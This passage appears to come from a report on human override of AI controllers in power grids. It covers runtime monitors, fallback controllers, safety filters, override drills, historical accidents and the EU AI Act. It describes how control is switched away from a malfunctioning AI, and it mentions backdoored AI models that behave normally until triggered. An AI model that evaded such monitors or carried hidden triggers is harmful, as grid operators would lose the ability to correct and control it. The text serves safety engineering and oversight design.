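The monitor could instead measure how fast the voltage is rising and switch when the predicted voltage reaches the limit. This avoids always assuming the worst case, but it is sensitive to noise. If two readings a second apart can each be wrong by 0.001, the measured rate can be wrong by 0.002 per second, which is as large as the rate in the example.

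*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied similar logic to a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the voltage of the solar panels' inverter, with a conventional controller as the fallback. The monitor made a decision every 3.2 milliseconds. It narrowed the permitted range by the most that the voltage and other quantities could change in one step, and checked that the fallback could still recover after the network's next command.

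To find out whether the monitor switched too early, the researchers replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. The limit was 0.4944 kV, and over 100 runs the monitor switched at 0.4921 kV on average. That left about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded the limit, which is enough time for an inverter to respond but not for a tap changer or a person.

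### What takes over, and how smoothly?

The microgrid's fallback was a droop controller, a long-established design that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to changes in power. With only the solar panels connected, it took 102 milliseconds on average to bring the voltage to its target, while the neural network took 68. But Damare and colleagues could prove, for their model of the microgrid, that the droop controller would keep the voltage within its limits.

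On a transmission grid, the fallback might be a set of ordinary voltage regulators and a rule for connecting reactors one at a time. A person can be the fallback only for slow tasks. In the voltage example, the voltage could in theory rise by 0.6 per unit in the five minutes an operator might need to take over. An automatic fallback therefore has to hold the grid steady until the operator understands the situation. Field crews are the last resort if the control room can no longer reach the equipment.

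Engineers disagree about how much they need to prove about the fallback. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, some want to verify the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic thoroughly, so that they can use a main controller that nobody can certify. Others make no assumptions about the fallback. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), for example, replace advance proof with checks during operation in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Roughly, the monitor accepts a command only if it has also checked a plan for keeping the system safe afterwards. If the next plan fails the check, the monitor uses the last plan that passed. In one case study, this prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft whose neural network controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

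Checking each plan with a model is attractive for grids, because proving that a fallback is safe for a whole transmission network would be extremely difficult. But the company then has to trust the model. Both approaches can also fail if the grid has physically changed. A fallback that is safe with every line in service may be unsafe after a storm brings down two of them.

Changing controllers can also disturb the grid. Suppose the AI has set a generator's voltage to 1.02 per unit and the fallback would choose 0.99. An abrupt change could upset neighbouring generators, so engineers design the fallback to start from the current setting. A common type of controller calculates its output as

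$$u = Ke + I$$

where $e$ is the difference between the target and the measured voltage, $K$ is a fixed number, and $I$ is a term that builds up from past differences. At the moment of transfer, the software sets $I = u_{AI} - Ke$, where $u_{AI}$ is the AI's last setting. The fallback's first output then equals the AI's last one, and it moves away from there gradually.

A gradual transfer takes time, which is a problem if the AI's last setting is endangering the grid. Moving from 1.02 to 0.99 at 0.005 per second takes 6 seconds, which is all the time allowed in the switching example. Engineers therefore have to choose the speed of the transfer and the switching point together.

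### Keeping the override path separate

An override button should block the AI's commands before they reach the equipment, preferably at the substation. A button that only sends the AI software a request to stop isn't much use, because it depends on the software the operator no longer trusts.

According to Sha, engineers need to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers planned for. On a grid, these requirements extend well beyond the software. If stop commands travel over the same network as the AI's commands, one failure can block both, much as Rogers lost remote access to its routers in 2022. The monitor also needs its own measurements, since a faulty voltmeter shared with the AI could give both the same wrong reading. If the AI's signals stop arriving,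 equipment at the substation should switch to the fallback without waiting for an instruction.

Installing the same program on a second computer protects against a broken computer but not against an error in the program. *GURU* (2026), which applies the Simplex pattern to groups of AI agents, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern is software faults shared by every identical copy and the established defence is to use different designs. The Boeing 777 has this kind of protection because its second controller uses older and simpler control laws.

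### Giving control back

If the monitor returned control to the AI as soon as the voltage fell to 1.037, the AI might push the voltage up again and trigger another switch. Damare and colleagues prevented this by returning control only when another switch was unlikely for a set number of steps. With only the solar panels connected, the fallback kept control for an average of 7 steps when they required two safe steps, and 16 steps, or about 0.05 seconds, when they required four.

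A grid company would want to wait much longer. In the voltage example, it could require the voltage to stay below 1.02 for ten minutes. Even at the highest rise rate, the AI would then have at least nine seconds before the voltage reached 1.038 again. The company should also require a person to approve returning control to the AI, after someone has found out why the monitor took over. There is usually time for this, because returning control is rarely urgent even when taking it away was.

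In the microgrid experiments, the researchers also retrained the network while the fallback was in control. When they required three or four safe steps, the retrained networks no longer failed in the cases that had triggered the switches to the fallback. But the researchers had retrained them on those same cases, and each new version could take control without separate testing. On a public grid, engineers should test a retrained controller as if it were new before it regains control.

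### Correcting commands without switching

If a command is only slightly too strong, a full switch is unnecessary. A safety filter changes the command just enough to keep the grid within its limits. Many filters use a control barrier function $h$, which is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. For the voltage limit in the example, $h = 1.05 - V$. The filter accepts only commands for which

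$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} \le \alpha\,(1.05 - V)$$

With $\alpha$ set to 0.1 per second, the voltage may rise by up to 0.002 per second at 1.03, by up to 0.001 at 1.04, and not at all at 1.05. The filter picks the command closest to the AI's own among those that meet this condition. The voltage then can't cross the limit, provided such a command exists and the filter's model of the grid is correct.

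In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) designed filters that use inverters to limit how far the frequency falls or rises after a sudden imbalance. The ideal version needs a central computer with a model of the grid, so they derived an approximate version that each inverter can run by itself, using its own estimates of the frequency and how fast it is changing. They also calculated how far the frequency might go past its limit because of delays and errors in those estimates. They tested the method on a detailed simulation of a standard grid with 39 buses (points where lines and equipment connect).

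Engineers can use such a bound to set a stricter limit in advance, much like the margin $e$ in the switching rule. But the bound holds only if the errors are no larger than they assumed. A filter that mismeasured the frequency as badly as some of California's solar inverters did in 2016 could respond to an emergency that didn't exist.

Other filters protect equipment. *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) describes a filter that enforces a hard limit on the current of a grid-forming inverter, which sets its own voltage rather than following the grid's. Under certain assumptions, the filter turns on only a finite number of times and then stays off. *Decentralized Safety-Critical Control of Resilient DC Microgrids with Large-Signal Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses barrier functions to keep voltages and currents within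 limits when an attacker tampers with a control input.

A filter can't make a small correction to an action such as opening a line. For these actions, researchers use a shield, which first simulates each action and blocks it if the result would be unsafe. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a shield on a simulated 14-bus grid that had lost a line. Each run lasted up to 200 steps, and the table shows averages over 20 runs.

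| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Blocked actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned controller with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield roughly tripled the learned controller's survival time, but lines still reached 114% of their limit on average, even though the shield was supposed to block any action that would push a line above 98%. This was probably because the shield replaced each blocked action with no action. After an outage, a line can stay overloaded unless something relieves it, so doing nothing isn't always a safe fallback.

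On a larger simulated grid, the learned controller without a shield survived all 200 steps, with a peak loading of 88%. The two-level controller with a shield did almost the same, with a peak of 87%. These results don't support Malik's conclusion that an ordinary learned controller is insufficient for grid control. The paper's numbers are also weak evidence because it is a single-author preprint that describes the shield's fallback in two different ways and still contains an instruction to insert the figures.

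### Google's cooling controller

Real equipment has used many of these protections since at least 2018. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system from Google and its AI company DeepMind that directly controlled cooling in several Google data centres. An earlier version only made recommendations, which operators found took too much effort to carry out.

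Every five minutes, the system sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. It then sent the best action to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own limits before carrying it out.

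If the AI broke a safety limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state, with a transfer designed to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time and return to the ordinary rules for running the cooling. These features cover most of the design described above, but Gamble and Gao don't report how often the system switched, how long a switch took or when the AI could take control again.

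Google kept its data center cooling AI within a narrower operating range for safety, which gave up some possible savings. The AI's improvement over historical energy performance rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. The earlier recommendation system had saved around 40% of cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), but the difference can't be attributed entirely to the safety limits. Savings figures for such systems aren't always directly comparable, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026).

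Little independent evidence about the system has appeared since. The most detailed follow-up, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), describes work by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane at two commercial sites. The companies modified the sites' control systems to switch safely between the AI and the ordinary rules, and alternated between the two each day. Energy use under the AI was about 9% lower at one site and 13% lower at the other.

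The AI at these sites rejected an action unless

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted value of a sensor reading, $\sigma$ is the disagreement among several neural networks, $\alpha$ sets the amount of caution and $u$ is the limit. If the networks predicted a water temperature of 6.4°C with a disagreement of 0.3°C, for example, and $\alpha$ was 2, the AI would plan for 7.0°C. This margin helps only when the networks disagree. If they all make the same mistake, $\sigma$ stays small. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't guarantee that future readings would stay within the limits, and small violations were acceptable in these buildings.

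They describe their algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts only the commercial sites as confirmed reinforcement learning. It excludes Google's data centres unless a public primary source shows that their controller uses reinforcement learning rather than predictive control.

A cooling system is also easier to override than a power grid, because water and air usually take minutes to warm up. After a bad action, the ordinary control rules can take over and often correct it before equipment overheats.

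### What does the protection cost?

A monitor can switch control away from the AI when nothing is wrong. If it checks the voltage once a second, it makes 86,400 checks a day. If a false reading crosses the switching point once in every 100,000 checks, the AI loses control needlessly about six times a week. Requiring three high readings in a row would prevent nearly all of these false switches if the errors were independent, but it would add two seconds to the response. To make up for the delay, the switching point in the example would have to fall from 1.038 to 1.034. If the voltage often reaches 1.035 on a normal night, the change may cause more unnecessary switches than it prevents.

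The company also loses the AI's benefits whenever the fallback is in control. At the two commercial sites, the benefit was an energy saving of 9% or 13%. The AI may also perform less well even when no switch happens, as Google's did when it stayed within its narrower range.

The monitor, the fallback and the separate control path also add complexity. Each can fail, and each needs maintenance even if it is rarely used. The formula that Damare and colleagues used to check whether the fallback could recover had 41 terms for a microgrid with one power source, 67 with two and 92 with three. They tested no larger system, and a transmission grid may have hundreds of power plants. If an AI controller saves only a little money, a company may do better to use it only to recommend actions, or to keep its conventional controller.

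### How can a company show that the override works?

Control-room staff want to be able to take manual control if a new tool malfunctions, according to Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*. To show that staff can do this, a company has to test the whole process, from the first sign of a fault until the grid is stable again.

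Deployment can begin with shadow operation, in which the AI receives live measurements but its commands don't reach the equipment. Engineers compare its commands with what the operators do and count how often the monitor would have switched control away from the AI. Over several months, this gives a good estimate of how often the monitor would switch unnecessarily, without risk to the grid. Shadow operation can't show how the grid would have responded to the AI's commands, because none of them took effect.

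While the AI is in control, the fallback can run in shadow to show that it is ready. Alternating control between the two in live operation is a stronger test. Luo and colleagues alternated daily to compare energy use in similar weather, which also regularly exercised the fallback and the transfer of control. A grid company could do the same for a slow task with a limited effect on the grid.

Engineers also need to cause faults deliberately, preferably in a simulator. They can freeze a sensor, delay messages, cut the connection to the AI or feed it false measurements. Damare and colleagues used an attack program to search 100,000 starting states for small changes in the measurements that would make the neural network act unsafely. It found eight such cases in the simplest version of the microgrid, and six and five in the other two. All of them broke the voltage limit when the network ran alone,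 and none did when the monitor was active. In 100 ordinary runs of each version, the monitor never needed to switch, so those runs couldn't show whether it would work.

Tests with real communication links can also reveal unexpected delays. In the microgrid experiments, the neural network ran on a computer outside the campus. Its outputs took 4.34 milliseconds to arrive, longer than the 3.2-millisecond control interval, so every action was one interval late. Engineers should also test faults in the monitor and the fallback, for example by giving the monitor a rise rate that is too low or taking two lines out of service before a switch. A simulator still can't test faults that its models leave out.

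People need their own drills. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that some important control-room tasks are so rare that a staff member may never perform them in an entire career but must still be able to. Taking over from a reliable AI could easily become one of these tasks. In a drill, the company should measure both how the transfer went and the state of the grid afterwards:

| Measure | What it shows |
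|---|---|
| Time from the fault to the switch | Whether the monitor or operator notices soon enough |
| Time from the switch until the fallback takes effect | Whether the allowance for $T$ is realistic |
| Highest and lowest voltage and frequency, and time outside limits | Whether the grid stayed safe during the transfer |
| Customers disconnected and reserves remaining | What the override cost and whether the grid could survive another fault |
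| Time until operators can run the grid without the AI | How long the automatic fallback has to hold |

Average takeover times can be misleading. Suppose 95 out of 100 takeovers take 5 seconds and the other five take 12. The average is 5.35 seconds, within the 6-second allowance in the voltage example. But in the slow cases, a voltage that starts at 1.038 and rises by 0.002 per second reaches 1.062. To protect the grid in those cases too, engineers would have to set $T$ to 12 seconds and switch at 1.026.

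If $n$ independent tests all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. A hundred successful tests are consistent with a failure rate of 3%, and showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A simulator can run that many automatic transfers, but operators can't do 3,000 drills, especially if the company has to repeat them after every major software update. The evidence that people can take over will always be weaker than the evidence for automatic transfers, so a company should design the automatic fallback to keep the grid safe even if the operator responds late.

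## Who should have the last word, the operator or the machine?

A company that has built a working override still has to decide who may use it and when. Operators will sometimes want to act differently from the automated system, and whichever has final authority will sometimes be wrong.

NERC's white paper on AI recommends that grid operators have the final input on actions that an AI system generates. The best argument for this is that automation responds only to the situations and measurements its designers planned for. In 2016, solar inverters in California disconnected because they miscalculated the grid's frequency, and in 2025 load shedding in Spain raised a voltage that was already too high. A person can notice that a reading makes no physical sense, or know something no sensor measures, for example that a crew is still working on a line. An operator, unlike a relay, also has to answer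 for the decision.

Protection engineers give some automatic functions priority over the control room, partly because people are too slow and partly because a frightened operator, even with minutes to think, may switch off the equipment that is saving the plant. In *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, Rajeshkumar M. (2026) describes how an operator's action can either start a hazardous event or prevent one, so a safety analysis has to allow for both. Engineers choose a relay's setting with time to calculate and test, so giving the relay the last word means trusting their decision over that of an operator who has a minute. Their decision is likely to be the better one only if they foresaw the event.

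A third position gives some authority to the people affected by these decisions. Mushkani (2025) argues in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* that residents can rarely pause or redirect the automated systems that run buildings, power grids and traffic signals, even when these systems harm them. If a program decides which district loses power, engineering skill isn't enough to judge whether the choice is fair.

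Three Mile Island and Knight Capital are hard cases for anyone who favours the operator, because in both people intervened and made things worse.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The water that cools a pressurised-water reactor is so hot that only high pressure keeps it from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, controls that pressure. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* gives the sequence of events on 28 March 1979:

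1. A relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened as intended, then failed to close. Coolant escaped through it for over two hours.
2. The operators relied on the misleading indicator light and believed that the valve had closed.
3. Emergency injection started automatically and pumped in 1,000 gallons of water a minute.
4. To hold the pressuriser's water level steady, the operators cut injection to less than 100 gallons a minute.
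5. Much of the reactor core was without water for long periods. The commission estimated that the metal tubes around the fuel failed in about 90% of the fuel rods.

The commission concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not cut back the injection. This is strong evidence for giving the machine priority.

But the operators were working with misleading information. Because the leak was at the top of the pressuriser, the water level there could be high while the reactor was losing water. The control room showed pressure and temperature, but nothing directly indicated that, at those readings, the water was turning into steam. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind.

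Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had made the same mistake in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open there too, and they interfered with the injection because the pressuriser level was rising. There were no serious consequences, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, warned the company about the danger 13 months before Three Mile Island and urged it to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none.

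The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators had turned an incident into a serious accident, but it pointed to poor training, confusing procedures, ignored warnings and the design of the control room as more fundamental causes.

The core would probably have been saved if the operators had had either better information or less authority. If the light had shown the valve's real position, they could have closed the backup valve, as the operators at Davis-Besse did. If they had been unable to reduce the injection, the core would have stayed covered whatever they believed. But permanently preventing operators from reducing injection would be dangerous in other accidents, because continued injection can threaten the reactor vessel.

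### Conditions for switching off a safety system

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first told operators not to override automatic safety systems "without careful review of plant conditions". The operators at Three Mile Island might have thought they had done such a review. The NRC changed the instruction within weeks.

The NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), issued 17 days after the accident for reactors built by Westinghouse, was stricter. Operators could override a safety system only if its continued operation would make the plant unsafe. Once low pressure had started the high-pressure injection, it had to keep running until one of two conditions held. Either both low-pressure pumps had been delivering enough water for at least 20 minutes, or the high-pressure injection had run for 20 minutes and

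$$T_{boil}(p) - T_{max} \ge 50\,°\mathrm{F}$$

where $T_{boil}(p)$ is the boiling point of water at the current pressure and $T_{max}$ is the highest temperature in the main coolant pipes. If the boiling point is 600°F, for example, the hottest pipe must be at 550°F or below. If the pressure then drops until water boils at 560°F, the margin is only 10°F and the operators have to restart the injection. This rule combines pressure and temperature, as the control room at Three Mile Island had failed to do. The bulletin also told operators not to base a decision on a single indicator when they had others to confirm it.

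The same bulletin also covered cases where operators might need to start injection themselves. At some Westinghouse plants, injection started automatically only when the pressure and the pressuriser's water level were both low. In a leak like the one at Three Mile Island, the level could stay high, so the automatic system might have failed to start injection for the same reason the operators cut it back. The NRC told these plants to make low pressure sufficient by itself, and told operators to start injection by hand at that pressure, whatever the level.

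Operators could therefore add protection freely but needed specific evidence to remove it. This rule is better than always giving either side the last word, but it is harder to apply to a grid than to a reactor. Adding cooling water is nearly always safe in a reactor that is losing coolant, whereas disconnecting more customers can help a grid when frequency is low and harm it when voltage is high. Grid engineers would have to write separate conditions for each automatic function.

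An override can also outlast the reason for it. The NRC's *Manual Override (Bypass) of Safety System Actuation Signals* (1978) described two events in which staff overrode signals so that they could ventilate a reactor building during normal operation, and unintentionally stopped the ventilation valves from closing automatically. The operators didn't know, and nothing in the control room continuously showed it. One company discovered in July 1978 that the problem had existed since 1 May. Displaying every active override, and having each one expire automatically after a set time, would make this less likely.

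### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, describes how one of Knight's automated systems lost over $460 million. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its eight servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which the company had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

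In July 2012, Knight installed new code that was activated by a marker on orders. The same marker had previously activated an older function called Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the marked orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked.

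Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which would have been sensible if that code had been at fault. But incoming orders still carried the marker, which activated Power Peg on any server without the new code. The override therefore spread the fault from one server to the other seven. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second.

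The staff had poor information too. Before trading opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, but the SEC considered them an opportunity to fix the problem in time. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their risk display didn't show the limit, gave no automatic warning and fell behind during heavy trading. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the account's limit.

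Knight's staff had the authority to disconnect the whole system but no rule for when to do it. No automatic control compared the orders leaving the system with those that had come in, although Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another part of the company.

Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an engineer's critique, warns against judging such people by facts learned only later. It quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who argues that listing what people should have done doesn't explain what they did. This is a good objection to blaming the staff for removing the new code, since they didn't know about the eighth server. It is weaker against a rule that disconnects the system when positions pass a limit, because nobody has to know the cause to follow the rule.

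Operators must diagnose a fault correctly to repair part of a system while it runs. They need to know much less to disconnect the system, provided that disconnection is safe. If a broker disconnects its trading system, some customers' orders go unfilled, but a grid controller needs a fallback ready to take over before operators disconnect it.

Neither case shows that operators should have less authority in general. In both, the people who intervened misunderstood what was happening in the system, and their employers had prepared them badly. The two cases are also a biased sample, because official commissions rarely investigate an override that prevented an accident. Overrides can help, as in the AWS outage of 2025, when engineers aided the recovery by turning off an automatic process that was taking working equipment out of service. But Three Mile Island does show that a well-designed machine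 can protect people from their own mistakes, so operators should have to meet stated conditions before they override a tested safety function.

### A right to override for residents

Mushkani's method has three levels of override:

| Who can order it | Longest duration | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | 4 hours | Immediate danger to safety or to the system |
| Municipal controller | 72 hours | Harm to fairness, accessibility or service beyond an agreed threshold |
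| Civic board with community members | 30 days | Serious harm that persists or affects the whole system |

Any resident may file a request but can't stop anything alone. The municipal controller and the board must cite a measurement that has crossed its threshold, such as 30 minutes without an accessibility service in a day or a predicted hazard rate of one in 10,000 hours. Engineers can act before the evidence is complete. Whoever orders the override can switch only to a fallback that engineers have already tested, and each override requires a public notice, a log and a report afterwards.

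For power cuts, the main measurement is a disparity ratio:

$$D = \frac{U_P / E_P}{U_G / E_G}$$

$U$ is the energy that customers needed but didn't receive, and $E$ is their total demand. $P$ stands for protected customers, who have medical or accessibility needs, and $G$ for everyone else. If $D$ is 1, the same share of each group's demand goes unmet. The override begins when $D$ reaches 1.2.

Mushkani simulated a day with a power shortage, keeping the total cut the same with and without the override.

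| | Protected customers (MWh lost) | Other customers (MWh lost) | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 49.72 | 26.78 | 5.61 |
| With override | 14.22 | 62.29 | 0.69 |

The fall in the ratio from 5.61 to 0.69 reverses the inequality. Other customers now lose about 1.45 times (1/0.69) as large a share of their demand as protected customers do. The published figures imply that other customers' demand was about three times that of protected customers, so if the cuts had been shared equally, protected customers would have lost about 19 MWh. The override moved nearly 5 MWh of that to other customers.

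This may well be right, since losing power is more dangerous for someone who depends on a medical device. But it is a decision to favour one group, and the cap of 1.2 sets only an upper limit on $D$. If the same cap protected the other customers, $D$ could not fall below 1/1.2, or about 0.83, and the simulated result would break the rule.

The simulation is weak evidence for the override itself. All the data are synthetic, and the original controller used cost weights that disadvantaged the protected group. The override also began automatically when $D$ crossed the threshold, so no resident, official or board took part. Mushkani in effect tested a second automatic rule, which a company could have built into the first controller.

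A simpler example from the same study is a stronger argument for human intervention. A community centre's heating program turned the temperature down at 20:00, although older people were using the building until 22:00. In the simulation, staff could tell the program that people were still there, without needing to understand how it worked. This removed two hours of discomfort and raised the building's energy use by about 1%.

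### Matching oversight to the decision

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose choosing the form of oversight according to the kind of decision. They add a fourth mode, human in command, to the familiar ones:

| Mode | What people do | Infrastructure decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Take no routine part, but set safety limits and fallbacks in advance | Balancing load within milliseconds, stopping a cascade |
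| Human on the loop | Watch, and take over if necessary | Steady operation, predicting maintenance needs |
| Human in the loop | Approve each action | Restoring service, reconfiguring the network |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and the point at which a problem goes to higher authority | Disasters, large failures, cyber-warfare |

One system can therefore use several modes at once, which suits a power grid. A relay can trip a line without approval while an operator approves each step of a restoration. However, the proposal is conceptual, and most of its detailed examples are robots that inspect or maintain equipment.

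It also leaves open who changes the mode, and how quickly. On 28 April 2025, Spain went from steady operation to a cascade and then to a national emergency in under two minutes. People couldn't have set new goals and limits in that time, so the human-in-command mode would have depended on limits they had already set. Sharma and Pursiainen themselves note that stress narrows people's attention and leads to more mistakes. The on-the-loop mode relies on people to watch a stable system for rare errors, which experiments show they do badly.

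### Who else could use the override?

An override that can switch off protection is valuable to an attacker. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers used the operators' own control systems to open breakers. Giving operators the last word did not protect the grid once attackers could issue the same commands.

Employees can misuse their access too. *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, guidance from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, warns that people with authorised access may pose a threat, including staff of vendors, contractors and suppliers. An attacker may also hide a way in beforehand. Sharma and Pursiainen describe altered AI models that appear to work normally until triggered, sometimes through a concealed "kill switch". Even without a stolen password, a false sensor reading could lead an operator or a monitor to shut down a healthy controller.

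Requiring two people to approve an override reduces the risk from insiders but makes a legitimate override slower. Suppose ten people have access and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming a threat in a given year. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that at least one is a threat is about 1%. If two have to act together, the chance that at least two are threats is about 0.0045%, assuming that the risks are independent, which they won't be if one attacker steals all the passwords. If each of the two operators on duty can respond in time 95% of the time, the chance that both can is only about 90%.

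It makes sense to require a second person for removing protection, but not for switching to a tested fallback. As long as the fallback still suits the state of the grid, an attacker who triggers a false switch can at worst make the grid run less efficiently for a while.

Public overrides carry a political risk. Mushkani mentions strategic overrides, where people use the procedure for their own advantage. For instance, a wealthy district might repeatedly ask to skip its turn in a series of planned power cuts. Time limits and published reasons would help, but the board would still need the independence to refuse such requests.

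### Choosing whom to disconnect

Load shedding is the hardest decision to assign. During a frequency collapse, only a machine can act fast enough. But some of the harm from cutting power may be permanent, and deciding who should bear it is a value judgement that neither a relay nor a shift operator is especially qualified to make.

The decision becomes easier if a company divides it up. Relays can determine when to disconnect customers and how many megawatts to cut. Public rules, agreed beforehand, can determine which districts go first and which customers are protected. When a shortage lasts for hours, operators can also use what they know about current conditions. If a school in a 12 MW district has opened as an emergency shelter, they could disconnect another 12 MW district instead, provided that they record the reason and don't reduce the total cut. Similarly, a municipal controller could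 pause an unfair rotation and replace it with another that saves as much power.

People will disagree about whether a clinic, a cold household or a factory most deserves protection from disconnection, and they cannot resolve this with a power-flow calculation. The relays will disconnect some customers before others even if nobody has discussed the order in advance.

| Decision | Time available | Can people undo it? | Value judgement | Who has the last word |
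|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip a faulty line | Milliseconds | Usually, but damage from a missed trip may be permanent | Small | The relay, with settings that engineers have tested |
| Connect a shunt reactor | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Small | The machine acts first, and the operator can reverse it |
| Switch an AI controller to its fallback | Seconds to minutes | Yes, if the fallback is ready | Small | Either the monitor or one operator |
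| Switch off a safety function | Minutes | Often not, if the function was needed | Small | The machine, until measurements meet stated conditions; then the operator, with a second person's approval |
| Approve tomorrow's switching plan | Hours | Mostly | Moderate, mainly about cost and risk | The operator |
| Disconnect customers to stop a collapse | Seconds | Only partly | Large | Relays for the timing and amount; public rules, set beforehand, for who loses power |
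| Rotate power cuts during a long shortage | Minutes to hours | Only partly | Large | The operator within public rules; a municipal controller or civic board can change the rotation but not the total cut |

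## What do laws and standards require?

Companies can mostly choose whether a person or an automated system makes the final decision, because few laws address the question. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require that people be able to override and stop certain AI systems. North American grid standards are already binding and give people authority over the grid, but they don't mention AI. The most detailed advice on AI in operational technology comes from security agencies and is voluntary.

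### When does grid AI count as high-risk in the EU?

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (Annex III, point 2). Railways aren't on this list, because the EU regulates railway equipment through separate product law.

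Whether a grid company has these duties depends on what counts as a "safety component". The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines it as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

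A learned voltage controller seems to meet the second half of the definition, because if it fails, voltage may rise until power plants disconnect. But a grid can't function without voltage control, so under the recital the controller looks like ordinary operating equipment. A recital can't overrule the definition, though a company that wanted to avoid the duties would probably rely on the recital.

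AI that disconnects lines to stop a cascade is a much clearer case of a safety component, while a program that forecasts market prices is clearly not one. TenneT's GridOptions falls in between. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but a tool that proposes the remedy arguably does more than that. The provider (the company that develops the system) decides for itself whether the exemption applies and must document its decision. The European Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines with examples.

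The Act also doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people. South Australia's dip counters and Spain's load-shedding relays would therefore fall outside it, as would almost all the automation behind the failures in earlier sections.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. The Commission had proposed the delay largely because technical standards weren't ready. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, authorities presume that a company that follows it complies with the parts of the Act it covers.

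AI systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but this exemption does not cover systems that public authorities use. A company could therefore install a controller in 2027 and run it for years without meeting the requirements.

### What will the AI Act require?

Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. It requires human approval of individual results only for certain biometric identification systems, where two people have to confirm a match. A program may therefore connect shunt reactors by itself, as long as people can oversee it.

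Article 14 lists what the person overseeing a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to interpret the system's output, remain aware of automation bias, and understand the system's limits well enough to notice anomalies. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

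That last requirement is the most valuable one for a power grid. To meet it, a company would need something like the tested fallback controllers described earlier. But the Act sets no time limit for reaching the safe state, and reversing an output may not undo its effects. For example, an operator might withdraw a command to open a breaker but be unable to restart the power plant that tripped as a result.

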